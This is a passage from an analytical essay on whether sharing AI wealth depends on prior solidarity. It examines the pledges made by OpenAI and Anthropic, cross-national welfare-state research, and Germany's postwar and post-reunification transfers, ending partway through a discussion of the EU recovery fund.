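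The benefits of medical research are harder to assign to one country. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes the open scientific datasets that the foundation is funding with more than $125 million. A drug that researchers discover with these datasets could help patients anywhere who can get it. Still, none of these programmes gives people in poor countries money of their own or a say in the foundation's spending.

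### The Anthropic founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Some made similar promises long before they were rich. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, joined Giving What We Can as a student in 2010, becoming its 43rd member. Members promise at least a tenth of their income to effective causes, and at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees have done so. Singer's argument about famine, which rests on duty rather than solidarity, inspired the founders of Giving What We Can.

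Anthropic's stock market listing documents describe the founders' 80% pledges as not legally binding and open to withdrawal. When the company listed in November 2026, the founders had not yet distributed any of the pledged money. Unlike the entrepreneurs in the Founders Pledge, they have only stated their intentions publicly.

| Promise | Who is bound | To whom | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
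| OpenAI's profit cap | OpenAI, its investors and its employees | OpenAI's nonprofit | The nonprofit and two attorneys general |
| The foundation's 26% | OpenAI, as towards any shareholder | The OpenAI Foundation | The foundation and two attorneys general |
| The $25 billion commitment | The foundation, with no deadline | No named recipient | Probably nobody, while the foundation keeps to its charitable purpose |
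| The founders' 80% | Nobody, legally | Causes the founders choose | Nobody |

If the founders keep their pledge, they will give up a great deal of money but retain their power. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that a majority of the seven will direct a single share with 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters. That share is separate from the stock they have pledged. Employees also have a selfish reason to pledge. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that the company gives them special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

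The pledge lets donors choose the recipients as well as the timing. Takvim reports that these donors want to use their wealth to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and that some employees favour animal welfare. Both may be excellent causes, but a founder could keep the pledge in full without giving anything to a farmer in Malawi.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund will be a limited-liability company. According to Boston 25 News, this form exempts it from the 5% spending rule and lets it disclose less than a foundation would. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says in the outlet's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

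### What protected the public's share

Concern for others probably did matter at the first of the three stages, when OpenAI agreed to share. Its founders had set up a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity before any investor was involved, and the cap preserved part of that idea when they needed capital. The cap also cost the first investors little at the time, because they gave up only returns above 100 times their investment, which few investors ever see.

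The phrase "all of humanity" left the nonprofit's board free to choose the recipients. Americans pressed the board hardest. In 2025 OpenAI appointed an advisory board that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta. The advisory board recommended that the company give the nonprofit more money and consult communities extensively about how AI affected them. No comparable group spoke for people in poor countries, and the early grants went almost entirely to American organisations.

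OpenAI was already moving away from the profit cap by the time it might have cost investors money. At the $500 billion valuation implied by the foundation's stake, anyone who invested when OpenAI was worth $5 billion would have had a hundredfold gain on paper, ignoring dilution from new shares. Investors pushed against the cap, and they had bargaining power because OpenAI needed their money to keep up with its rivals.

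The law was the main reason the nonprofit did not lose its entire claim on OpenAI's future profits. That claim was charitable property, so OpenAI could not simply cancel it, and two public officials could take the company to court. Reputation also mattered, because months of criticism from former employees and charities made it harder for those officials to approve a deal that underpaid the nonprofit. Neither official had to feel solidarity with people abroad, but both answered to American voters. California's attorney general obtained a promise that OpenAI would stay in California, and nobody in the negotiations was responsible for asking what share of the money would go to poorer countries.

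Private enforcement has failed so far. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, asked a federal court to undo the restructuring and award $150 billion in damages. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that the court did not decide whether OpenAI had acted lawfully. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the time limits barred claims for harms before certain dates in 2021 and 2022, several years before the cap ended. A donor who waits to see whether a company will share its fortune may therefore lose the right to sue. Most of the people a charity is meant to benefit never have that right, because American courts usually leave such cases to the attorney general.

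Supporters of pre-agreed sharing can reply that OpenAI was revising its own terms, so the case is weak evidence about agreements with outside parties. This reply has considerable merit, because the cap was a promise to a nonprofit that shared its leadership with the company. In 2019, three of the nonprofit's eight board members, including Altman, worked for the company. An independent trust with its own lawyers would have had no reason to accept less to help OpenAI raise money. The history of the cap is therefore stronger evidence against promises that the giver can rewrite, such as the Anthropic founders' pledges, than against a contract with an independent trust.

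Outside investors had signed the cap and outside officials could defend it, but it lasted only six years. An independent trust might also agree to a change. If OpenAI had offered such a trust $130 billion in shares for a claim that might never pay anything, a prudent trustee could have accepted. The trust could then have spent that wealth on the people it was set up to help, but it would no longer have had a claim to most of the money if OpenAI made an enormous fortune, which was the case the agreement was meant for.

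## Welfare states: did cohesion come first?

OpenAI's nonprofit had to rely on a company keeping its word. A government can tax instead, but it needs enough voters and politicians to want the tax to continue. National welfare states are the largest test of the circularity objection because they move far more money from richer to poorer strangers than charities do. They also vary widely in size. Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote (2001) found that government spending averaged 48% of GDP in the European Union and 36% in the United States. Subsidies and transfers to households together made up almost twice as large a share of the economy in Europe as in the United States.

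If redistribution needs prior solidarity, the most generous welfare states should be the ones whose citizens already felt close to one another when they built them.

### Race and the gap between the United States and Europe

*Why Doesn't the US Have a European-Style Welfare System?*, which reported these figures, gave two reasons for the gap. Many white Americans disliked redistribution because a disproportionate number of the poor were black. American political institutions also held back the growth of a socialist party and limited the power of the poor.

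Alesina and Glaeser estimated the effect of both reasons in *Fighting Poverty in the US and Europe* (2004). According to Pontusson's review, *The American Welfare State in Comparative Perspective* (2006), they compared 53 countries and found that more racially divided countries had lower social spending. After adjusting for national income, they attributed 40% to 60% of the spending gap between the United States and Western Europe to racial division. They attributed about half to proportional representation, under which parties win seats in line with their votes. In Harvard Magazine's *Down and Out in Paris and Boston*, Alesina described the racial effect as "an effect of trust", because people tend to trust members of their own racial group more than others.

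The findings on race and electoral rules are harder to combine than they seem, because the first depends on including some thirty developing countries and the second appears only among rich ones. Pontusson also points out that European countries all had low scores for racial division but spent very different amounts. Race therefore cannot explain why government spending was 60% of GDP in Sweden and 38% in Britain.

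Belgium is a difficult case because it is deeply divided by language yet has one of Europe's largest welfare states. Alesina and Glaeser reply that the Flemish majority was historically poorer than the French-speaking minority, so redistribution did not mean that a majority paid for a minority. This is plausible, but it changes the theory, because the obstacle is then poverty concentrated in a minority, which an index of diversity does not measure. When the Kent Clark Center asked a panel of economists about the theory, Richard Blundell similarly asked whether inequality between races mattered more than race itself. Markus Brunnermeier suggested Canada as a possible counterexample.

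Even in the United States, racial hostility can reduce redistribution without making anyone less willing to pay for it. Woojin Lee and John Roemer, whose work Pontusson discusses, distinguish two effects. In the "anti-solidarity effect", voters oppose transfers because they think the recipients don't deserve them. In the "policy bundle effect", a voter who wants higher benefits may still vote for a party that opposes them, because he prefers its position on race. Only the anti-solidarity effect supports the claim that payers must feel solidarity with recipients.

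### Which way the influence runs

Cohesion and redistribution could also be linked because redistribution creates cohesion, or because something else, such as a competent civil service, creates both. Alesina and Glaeser accept part of this, arguing that politicians stir up racial hatred when it helps their policies, so some of the hostility may result from political fights over welfare.

*Public Goods and Ethnic Divisions* (Alesina, Baqir and Easterly, 1999) uses 1990 data to compare 1,020 American cities, 304 metropolitan areas and 1,386 urban counties, all under the same national government. Its index of diversity is the chance that two residents picked at random belong to different ethnic groups. The index is about 0.3 in a town that is 82% white and 18% black.

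They estimate that a city with a diversity index of 0.3 spends about 2.5 percentage points less of its budget on roads than a city where everyone belongs to the same group. The average city spends 11%. For counties, the same difference in diversity lowers the share spent on education by about 3 percentage points and the share spent on welfare by about 1.5. These estimates control for income, education, inequality, age and population size.

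But the more diverse counties spent more in total, by about $120 per person for the same difference in the index, so diversity changed what local governments bought without making them smaller. The theory behind the study also does not require hostility between groups. If two groups live in different parts of a city, they want roads in different places, and each may prefer lower taxes to a road that suits the other. This explanation does not apply to cash, which is equally useful in any neighbourhood. The result for welfare, which is fairly small, is therefore the most relevant to sharing AI wealth.

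Families also choose where to live, so people who value public services may avoid certain places for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. To address this, Alesina, Baqir and Easterly followed the same counties from 1960 to 1990. Once they included all the other factors, the effect of diversity on education and roads disappeared. They give this result little weight, partly because the diversity index had changed by only 0.04 in the typical county, too little to study well. Their evidence therefore comes almost entirely from comparing different places, the kind of comparison most open to other explanations.

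Miguel (2004) provided a better test in *Tribe or Nation?*, which compared two nearby rural districts on either side of a colonial border, Busia in Kenya and Meatu in Tanzania. The districts had similar geography and history, but after independence Tanzania worked much harder to build a nation by promoting a common language, teaching a shared identity in schools and reforming local government. In the Kenyan district, areas with average ethnic diversity had 25% less primary school funding per pupil than areas with a single ethnic group. In the Tanzanian district, the difference was close to zero.

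Colonial powers drew the border, so local attitudes to sharing cannot explain which government a village ended up with. But the comparison covers only two countries, which differ in other ways, and it has no data from before the policies began. If Miguel's interpretation is right, the evidence supports both sides of the argument about circularity. Diverse communities in Kenya raised less money, as the objection predicts, but Tanzania's government seems to have created solidarity within about forty years without first making people alike.

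India's states provide more cases within one country. They share a constitution, and their governments account for about 90% of public spending on education and health. In *Subnationalism and Social Development*, Prerna Singh (2015) studied all the Indian states from the 1960s to the 2000s, and two of them over a longer period. She argues that states whose people identify strongly with the state spend more on schools and health, and have higher literacy and fewer infant deaths. She attributes this to leaders who share this identity and so treat the welfare of the whole state as their own concern.

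Singh's main example is Kerala, which has exceptional social development although religion and caste divide its population. In *We-ness and Welfare* (2011), she concludes that a felt "we-ness" matters more than measured diversity. Good schools could also make people proud of their state, so the statistics alone cannot show whether solidarity or welfare came first. But in 1891, long before the modern welfare programmes, people from several castes and religions in Travancore, now part of Kerala, petitioned together against outsiders who held the best government jobs.

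This sequence supports the view that solidarity precedes redistribution. But the solidarity was fairly new, and Singh argues that elites created it because they needed allies in their competition for power, not necessarily because they cared about the poor. The identity they promoted later gave poor people a claim on the state.

### What happens when people think about immigrants

An experiment can show which way the influence runs, at least for opinions. Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva (2022), in *Immigration and Redistribution*, surveyed 22,506 native-born residents of France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, Britain and the United States. They randomly chose whether each person answered questions about immigration before or after questions about redistribution, so any difference between the two groups' answers must come from the order or from chance.

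| Answer | Immigration questions second | Immigration questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred tax rate on the richest 1% | 37.1% | 35.2% |
| Preferred tax rate on the poorer half | 10.9% | 11.9% |
| Consider inequality a serious problem | 59% | 56% |
| Pledge more than the median to charity | 47% | 42% |

The charity question was a small version of pre-agreed sharing. Everyone entered a lottery for $1,000 and decided, before knowing the result, how much of the prize they would give to charities for people on low incomes. Thinking about immigrants made people less generous, although nobody had told them that immigrants would receive the money.

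The effects are modest, and the survey measured them within minutes. Still, a political campaign can remind voters about immigrants every day. Voters also begin with mistaken beliefs. Americans thought on average that legal immigrants made up 36% of the population, when the figure was about 10%. Showing people the correct figures did not make them more willing to redistribute. A video about a hard-working immigrant had somewhat more effect, but did not fully offset the effect of raising the subject.

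The best predictor of opposition to redistribution was the belief that immigrants take advantage of the welfare system. People who saw immigrants as culturally distant were, if anything, slightly more supportive, once the researchers controlled for other beliefs. Many respondents thus seem to have cared less about whether recipients shared their way of life than about whether they would do their part, much as the nurse in Leeds expects of the miners.

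Outside the laboratory, the effect of immigration on support for welfare is much harder to establish. Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 research teams the same international survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces support for social policies. More than half of the teams' estimates showed no clear effect, about a quarter were negative and about a sixth were positive. In a later analysis of the same project, George Borjas and Breznau (2024) found that teams that favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects than teams that opposed it. A single study that finds an effect in either direction is therefore weak evidence.

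### How much diversity affects trust

Alesina argues that American spending is low because diversity reduces trust, and lower trust reduces redistribution. Dinesen, Schaeffer and Sønderskov (2020), in *Ethnic Diversity and Social Trust*, tested whether diversity reduces trust by combining 1,001 estimates from 87 studies. They found that people in more diverse places trust others less, with an average partial correlation of −0.026. This figure measures the link on a scale from −1 to 1, after each study has allowed for other factors.

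Squaring the correlation shows that diversity accounts for about 0.07% of the remaining variation in trust. This figure is a slightly unfair test of the theory, because most differences in trust are between individuals who live in the same place. Dinesen and colleagues estimate that places account for at most about 10% of the variation. On that basis, diversity still accounts for only about 0.7% of the differences between places.

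The link between diversity and trust is about twice as strong for trust in neighbours as for trust in people generally. It is also almost three times as strong when researchers measure diversity in a neighbourhood instead of a whole country. At the national level, researchers could not distinguish the link from zero. Welfare states depend mainly on trust between strangers across a country, where the evidence for the link is weakest.

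Most of the 87 studies compared different people at one time, so they do not show that diversity causes distrust. People who trust less may move to different areas, and members of minorities report less trust wherever they live. When studies took account of whether each person belonged to a minority, the link between diversity and distrust shrank by about a third. An experiment in the Norwegian army suggests that distrust can fall. Recruits who shared a room with members of ethnic minorities for eight weeks trusted minorities more in later games played for money. However, few citizens live and work this closely with the people their taxes support.

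These results make it unlikely that diversity alone prevents a country from redistributing. But a specific division, such as the one left by slavery in the United States, could still hinder redistribution much more than an average across countries and ethnic groups can show.

### Fear of socialists

Germany created the first national system of social insurance, but its founder, Chancellor Otto von Bismarck, had little interest in social solidarity. In 1878 he persuaded parliament to ban socialist organisations and meetings. He then introduced insurance for sickness in 1883, accidents in 1884, and disability and old age in 1889. He argued openly that workers who expected a pension would be more contented and easier to govern.

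Fear of unrest was enough to start a welfare state, but only a small one. The insurance cost the rich little at first, because workers and employers paid most of the contributions and old-age pensions began only at 70. The plan failed to weaken the socialists, whose share of the vote rose from about 6% in 1881 to almost 20% in 1890, but the insurance survived.

Alesina and Glaeser are usually cited for the effect of race, but their account also includes fear. They trace proportional representation to strong unions and socialist parties. In France, Germany and Italy, they argue, workers forced constitutional change only after military setbacks had weakened the government's power to repress them. Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote also note that revolutionaries, or elites facing the threat of violence, set up many European institutions. On this account, about half of the American gap reflects the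 bargaining power of the poor and is not directly related to how anyone felt about them.

### Insurance for the middle classes

The historian Peter Baldwin doubted that workers and their parties deserved most of the credit for welfare states. In *The Politics of Social Solidarity* (1990), he compared Britain, France, Germany, Denmark and Sweden over a century and found that broad welfare programmes succeeded when they served farmers, shopkeepers and other middle-class people as well as workers.

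In Denmark, landowners paid for poor relief through local taxes. Farmers therefore supported the pension law of 1891, which moved much of the cost to the national government and to taxes on townspeople's purchases. After 1945, the middle classes in Britain and Sweden gained from universal pensions because earlier means tests had excluded them. French and German shopkeepers and farmers, by contrast, were doing well enough after the war to refuse to share a scheme with industrial workers. When their businesses declined and fewer young people joined them, they began asking for the workers' help.

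Baldwin's cases show how self-interest can lead to redistribution. As Pontusson notes, low-paid workers face more risk than high-paid ones, so even insurance that pays higher benefits to higher earners tends to favour the poor. For example, one worker might earn $20,000 and have a 10% chance of losing a year's work, while another earns $80,000 and has a 2% chance. An insurance scheme pays each 60% of lost wages and charges both the same percentage of pay.

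| | Earns $20,000 | Earns $80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | $1,200 | $960 |
| Contribution, at 2.16% of pay | $432 | $1,728 |
| Expected gain or loss | +$768 | −$768 |

The better-paid worker might accept this expected loss for the sake of security, especially if no private company sells the same cover. She does not have to care about the other worker, but she must face a similar risk and be unable to get cheaper cover with other well-paid people. The French and German shopkeepers refused to join as long as they thought they could manage better alone.

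AI might spread such risks more evenly within a rich country. If it threatens the jobs of lawyers and programmers as well as call-centre workers, people who have never needed welfare may want insurance against losing their careers.

### War and the claim that the rich owe a debt

John Dryzek and Robert Goodin argue in "Risk-Sharing and Social Justice" (1986) that war also made people's risks more alike. During the Second World War, nobody in a British city could be sure whose house a bomb would hit next. Private insurers refused to cover the damage, so in 1941 the government set up a compulsory scheme. They think this shared danger led people to reason impartially out of self-interest, because anyone might need help. They found support for this in the growth of postwar welfare spending, both in Britain and across countries.

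This is Buchanan and Tullock's insurance argument, with a real war in place of an imagined constitution. It explains why people agreed to share better than it explains why they kept paying after the bombing stopped. They may have kept paying partly because sickness and old age were still uncertain. Shared danger also tends to create real solidarity, which historians can hardly separate from prudence in people who felt both. War was not necessary for a large welfare state, since Sweden stayed out of both world wars and built one of the largest.

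Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage give war a different role in *Taxing the Rich* (2016). They studied twenty countries over two centuries and found that high taxes on the rich came mainly from wars that needed mass armies. The top American income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Countries that did not mobilise for the First World War raised their top rates much less. Democracy and high inequality did not reliably lead to high taxes on the rich.

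They argue that voters saw the taxes as compensation. Governments had conscripted young men, most of them not rich, while owners of capital stayed at home and often profited from the war. Taxing those profits made the sacrifice somewhat more equal. A voter could accept this argument without any affection for the poor, and a rich person could accept it as a way to settle a debt. This reasoning is therefore closer to the belief that the recipients own a share than to solidarity. But soldiers and taxpayers were also fellow citizens in a common struggle, so the motives overlapped here too.

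The American example shows that a state can start taking a large share of the highest incomes within three years, but that money paid for the war. Voters who agree that AI companies should pay more tax have not yet agreed to give the proceeds to anyone in particular.

### Whether welfare programmes create trust

If institutions produce solidarity, a programme started out of fear or self-interest could later gain firmer support from that solidarity. Staffan Kumlin and Bo Rothstein looked for this effect in "Making and Breaking Social Capital" (2005), using Swedish surveys from the late 1990s. They compared people who had used universal services, which are open to everyone, with people who had applied for means-tested help, which goes only to those who can prove need.

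Contact with means-tested services was associated with lower trust in other people, and contact with universal services tended to be associated with higher trust. Kumlin and Rothstein suggest that means testing creates suspicion because officials have to check whether applicants are telling the truth, and applicants have a reason to hide what they own. A universal child allowance requires little checking and gives recipients little reason to hide anything.

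People who need means-tested help have often lost jobs or homes, and those experiences could reduce their trust before they meet an official. Kumlin and Rothstein allowed for income, class and several other differences, but the people they compared, like those in many studies of diversity, had not been assigned to groups at random. The comparison of 76 countries found that historical trust predicts today's welfare states, which suggests that trust shapes welfare states rather than the reverse.

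Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme made a related argument in "The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality" (1998). Using data from eleven rich countries, mostly from the mid-1980s, they found that countries that aimed benefits narrowly at the poor reduced inequality less than countries that included everyone. They argued that inclusive programmes have larger budgets because middle-class voters pay more willingly for programmes they also use.

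A universal programme needs a much larger budget than a targeted one to help the poorest equally. Suppose the poorest fifth of a country earn 4% of all income and everyone pays the same rate of tax. If the government spends $1 billion on that fifth alone, they gain $960 million after paying their share of the tax. If it divides the money equally among the whole population, they gain $160 million, so the universal programme would need six times the budget.

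Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the paradox. Lane Kenworthy, in *Progress for the Poor* (2011), found that the pattern had faded by the 2000s. Ive Marx, Lina Salanauskaite and Gerlinde Verbist (2013) used more countries and newer data, and found no reliable link between targeting and weaker redistribution. The original study covered only eleven countries, so a few policy changes could alter the result. Universal benefits may still help build support, but it would be risky to assume that they will multiply a budget by six.

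### Agreeing, choosing and paying within one state

The history of welfare states is evidence against the strict claim that no agreement is reached without prior solidarity. Bismarck acted from fear, Danish farmers wanted lower local taxes, and wartime voters wanted equal sacrifice. But these people already lived under governments that could enforce obligations between them. A country that wanted to share AI wealth among its own citizens would start with the same advantage and could rely on insurance and bargaining power as well as goodwill.

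Feelings about who belongs seem to matter more in choosing recipients. When the United States created Social Security pensions in 1935, Congress left out farm and domestic workers, a group that included roughly two-thirds of black workers. Historians disagree about how far racism explains this, because officials also expected trouble collecting contributions from farms and private homes. Congress added most of these workers in the 1950s. A national AI dividend could also begin by excluding some people, most likely immigrants, and whether coverage later widened would depend on politics.

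Because taxes are compulsory, a welfare programme doesn't need each payer to be willing. It needs only enough political support to survive, and its recipients can supply much of that by voting. Contributions also help sustain support. German workers who had paid into Bismarck's pension scheme could say that they had earned their pensions, and the scheme outlasted the empire that created it. People who received an AI dividend from a tax on companies would have no record of contributions, so they would need another reason to regard the money as theirs.

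## German taxpayers and four groups of recipients

In comparisons between welfare states, both the payers and the recipients differ. German history comes closer to holding the payers constant. Since 1949, German taxpayers have paid for four groups: Germans who lost homes or property in the Second World War, East Germans, citizens of other euro-area countries, and people in poor countries. If solidarity sets the amount, the first two groups should have received the most and the last group the least.

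German taxpayers did become richer. West Germans in 1950 were still rebuilding bombed cities, while Germans today are among the richest people in the world, so the later payments should have been easier to afford.

### Expellees and war victims

At the end of the Second World War, about 12 million Germans fled eastern Europe or were driven out by the new authorities. La Lumia and Nachum (2025), in *Displacement and Compensation in Germany after the First and Second World Wars*, put the number who settled in western Germany at about 8 million. Many arrived with nothing.

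*Integrating Forced Migrants* (Braun, 2017) reports that by September 1950 expellees made up 16.5% of the West German population, and that their share ranged from 1.8% in one south-western county to 41.2% in a northern one. Their new neighbours often resented them, and some parties campaigned openly against them. *Settlement Location Shapes Refugee Integration* (Braun and Dwenger, 2019) found that where expellees and locals had different religions, such parties did better and fewer expellees married locals. Nearly all the expellees were German by nationality and language, so a shared nationality did not guarantee a warm welcome.

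Under the Equalisation of Burdens Act of August 1952, West Germany nevertheless imposed a levy on anyone whose assets had survived the war. Bach (2011), in *Lastenausgleich aus heutiger Sicht*, gives the basic rate as 50% of the assessed value, which owners paid in quarterly instalments until 1979. A family with DM 60,000 of taxable property would have owed DM 30,000, or about DM 1,000 a year for thirty years, before interest. Most owners could pay this from their income without selling anything. The money compensated people for part of their losses and funded loans for homes and businesses.

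A levy of half of everyone's property was much less drastic than it sounds. An emergency levy that preceded the Act raised about DM 1.5 billion in the year to March 1951, roughly 1.5% of West Germany's national income. Parliament had fixed the payments in marks, so the burden shrank as the economy quickly grew. National income rose about fourteenfold in cash terms between 1950 and 1979, so a constant DM 1.5 billion a year would have fallen to about 0.1% of it.

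Officials described the levy as an act of solidarity. Erich Kaufmann, a legal adviser to Chancellor Adenauer, wrote in 1963 that West Germany had no legal duty to compensate the expellees and had done so out of "national solidarity" and a shared fate. But politicians at the time also had less generous reasons. In 1950 a leading Social Democrat warned that the expellees' misery could become "fuel, even dynamite" for extremists, as unemployment had been for the Nazis in 1930. Expellees could also vote, and their own party won 23% of the vote in the northern state of Schleswig-Holstein in 1950, two years before the Act, and joined the federal government in 1953.

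National feeling more clearly influenced who could claim. Expellees without German citizenship had to show that they belonged to the German people by descent, language, upbringing and culture, and that they had identified themselves as German. Jewish survivors from the same regions could claim only under a special rule that Germany agreed with Israel in 1952, and they had to prove that they had been culturally German before the Nazis persecuted them. This solidarity was strong enough to redistribute money, but La Lumia and Nachum point out that the idea of a community compensating its own members closely resembled the Nazi "people's community".

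A comparison with expellees in East Germany helps to separate the effect of nationality from that of shared institutions. About 4 million expellees ended up in the Soviet zone. They were as German as those in the West and had lost as much, but they lived under a different government and received nothing from the West German levy. In 1994, after reunification, a law gave them a single payment of DM 4,000 each. The earlier lack of payments does not show that West Germans did not care, because East Germany's communist government would have objected to West German officials paying compensation there, but it does show that caring was not enough without a state that could get money to the recipients.

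The Weimar Republic had tried something similar after the First World War. Its law of 1921 nominally covered about 20% of property losses, close to the 22% under the Act of 1952. Then hyperinflation destroyed the value of the payments, and many of the people who had lost their homes turned against the republic. Appeals to national unity were at least as common in 1921 as in 1952, so the different outcomes owed more to a stable currency and a growing economy in the 1950s than to a stronger feeling of unity.

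The compensation probably helped West Germany's stability, but it did not make the expellees as well off as locals. Braun summarises research showing that in 1971 they still had lower incomes and less wealth than locals who had been comparable before the war. Only their children caught up. A separate 1953 law, which gave expellees priority at job centres and cheap business loans, did not measurably speed up their integration.

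### East Germans after 1990

Eastern Germany received much larger sums after reunification. By official figures, public transfers in 1995 were about DM 140 billion, or around 4% of Germany's national income, after subtracting the taxes and contributions that easterners paid to the federal government. Published estimates of the total over the first quarter-century range from about €1.3 trillion to €2 trillion, depending on what counts as a transfer. Much of the money paid for pensions and unemployment benefits that easterners became entitled to when the West German system expanded to include them.

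The best-known part is the solidarity surcharge, which is a percentage of the payer's tax bill. At the current rate of 5.5%, someone who owes €40,000 in income tax pays an extra €2,200. The government first imposed it for a year in 1991, brought it back in 1995 at 7.5%, and lowered the rate to 5.5% in 1998. Easterners pay it too, and the revenue goes into the general federal budget. In 1995 it raised about DM 26 billion, less than a fifth of that year's net transfers. Borrowing, other taxes and social insurance contributions covered the rest, and few payers could have said how much of their own money went east.

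Many West Germans felt a bond with East Germans in 1989 and 1990, and this helped make unification possible. But voters did not know how much it would cost them. Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised before the December 1990 election that unity would need no tax increases, and he defeated a rival who had warned about the cost. The first surcharge followed within months. So although the election is good evidence that West Germans wanted unity, it is poor evidence that they were willing to give up 4% of their income for it.

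Fear of migration gave West Germans another reason to pay. About 344,000 people left East Germany for the West in 1989. Demonstrators in the East chanted that if the West German mark did not come to them, they would go to it. Kohl's government introduced the mark in the East in July 1990, partly to persuade people to stay. A West German with no affection for easterners could still prefer paying for pensions in Leipzig to competing with new arrivals for flats and jobs in Munich.

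This fear explains the early decisions better than the later payments. By 2017 slightly more people were moving from west to east than from east to west. The transfers continued anyway, because easterners had become citizens of the same state, with the same claim to a pension and the same vote as westerners. To stop the payments, a government would have had to take away legal rights from about a fifth of the population.

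Comparing payments to the East before and after 1990 shows the importance of membership. East Germans were already fellow nationals in 1988, and West German politicians called them brothers and sisters, but official payments to the East were a small fraction of 1% of national income. These payments included fees for road access to West Berlin and about DM 3.4 billion over a quarter of a century to free political prisoners. By 1991, transfers were around 4% of national income. National feeling cannot have grown fast enough to explain that increase. It mattered because it made East Germans the one foreign population that West Germany was prepared to admit as a group.

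National feeling did not produce a second Equalisation of Burdens either. President Richard von Weizsäcker suggested using private wealth again to help pay for reunification, and parliament discussed a property levy in the 1990s, but Bach reports that the proposal failed for lack of a majority. West Germans had accepted a levy on half of their assessed property for expellees, many of whom they disliked, but owners in the 1990s, who had far more to spare, would not accept one for East Germans. Perhaps a visible sacrifice was unnecessary because the government could now borrow, which it could hardly do in 1949.

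Since 2021 most people have been exempt from the surcharge. Crellin (2025), in *German top court upholds reunification solidarity tax*, reports that only the top 10% of earners still pay it, along with businesses and investors. Six politicians from the pro-market Free Democratic Party argued that the tax had lost its justification thirty years after reunification. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaint on 26 March 2025, finding that the extra costs of reunification had not clearly ended (BVerfG, 2025). According to PwC's *Federal Constitutional Court confirms solidarity surcharge*, the judges also held that lawmakers must keep checking whether the tax is still needed, because such a tax may not run forever.

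Many who still pay the surcharge would like to stop. Bavaria's finance minister called the judgment disappointing and said that thirty years of the surcharge were enough (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2025). The companies and high earners who agree with him still have to pay. Whatever supported the surcharge in 1995, it now depends on the law and on a majority of voters who no longer pay it themselves.

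### Euro-area countries

Citizens of other euro-area countries share a currency and many laws with Germans, but they do not vote in German elections. In late 2009 a new Greek government revealed that its predecessor had seriously understated the country's debts. Greece, Ireland and Portugal soon needed rescue loans. Euro-area governments set up a €440 billion fund, and Germany guaranteed about 27% of it. Germany's maximum liability later rose to €211 billion, about 8% of its annual national income.

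*Preferences for International Redistribution* (Bechtel, Hainmueller and Margalit, 2014) reports a survey of about 5,000 German voters in January 2012. Bailout payments were favoured by 27.5% and opposed by 61%. Two-thirds wanted Germany to pay less into the bailout fund, and fewer than 5% wanted it to pay more.

The researchers then looked for what distinguished supporters from opponents. Income, unemployment and the employer's trade with Europe barely predicted which side voters took, even among the well-informed. Self-interest should have made high earners more opposed, for fear of tax rises, and people in export industries more supportive, to save their customers. People who owned shares were somewhat more favourable, but mainly if they had very low incomes, which is hard to explain by self-interest.

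Attitudes to other people predicted opposition to the bailouts much more strongly. The survey included a raffle for a €100 voucher, and respondents could promise part of it to charity if they won. Those who promised more than half were 12 percentage points less likely to oppose the bailouts than those who promised nothing. People who took the most interest in events beyond their own community were about 30 points less likely to oppose them than people who took little interest.

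These results suggest that concern for others matters, but they do not quite show solidarity. A gift to a charity may show only altruism, and a person can follow foreign news closely without feeling any bond with Greeks. The data are also correlational. And even if self-interest does not explain why Germans disagreed with each other, it may still explain why their country paid.

One experiment in the survey points towards that possibility. Bechtel and colleagues told each respondent that Germany would contribute €123 billion, €189 billion, €211 billion or €418 billion, with the figure chosen at random. Opposition averaged 46% across the whole sample, and was 16 percentage points higher among people given the highest figure than among those given the lowest. Rich and poor reacted in much the same way, so people seem to have worried about the cost to Germany rather than their own tax bills.

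In a second analysis of German opinion in early 2012, *Policy design and domestic support for international bailouts*, Bechtel, Hainmueller and Margalit (2017) asked people to judge bailout packages with different terms. Among voters, 23% rejected every package they saw, 2% accepted all of them, and the other three-quarters decided case by case. Raising Germany's share of the total from 19% to 53% increased opposition by about a fifth, even when the amount Germany paid stayed the same. Voters preferred packages that required the recipient to cut its spending, but not ones that required it to dismiss public employees.

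So most Germans' solidarity with other Europeans had no fixed limit. They wanted to know whether others were doing their part, as people do when they judge welfare claimants at home. This is fairly encouraging for supporters of AI benefit sharing, because a government can change the terms of an agreement much faster than it can change how its citizens feel about foreigners.

In September 2011 the German parliament approved an expansion of the rescue fund by 523 votes to 85, although most Germans opposed it. Politicians from nearly every major party supported the expansion because a Greek collapse could have spread to larger economies and to German banks. But public opinion probably influenced the form of the help, which Greece received as loans with strict conditions. By 2018, according to the German government, Germany had earned about €2.9 billion in interest on Greek debt. The loans were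 also partly a gift, because Greece paid less interest and had longer to repay than any private lender would have allowed, though economists disagree about the size of the gift.

### The recovery fund of 2020

During the debt crisis, Chancellor Angela Merkel refused to let euro-area countries borrow together. In May 2020, two months into the pandemic, she and President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed that the European Union borrow €500 billion and give it to the regions struggling most. In July the EU's governments agreed on €750 billion, including €390 billion in grants. The EU will repay the debt from its common budget by 2058. Germany covers about a quarter of that budget and was due to receive a little under €30 billion of the grants, so its net cost should be roughly €65 billion, or 2% of one year's national income.

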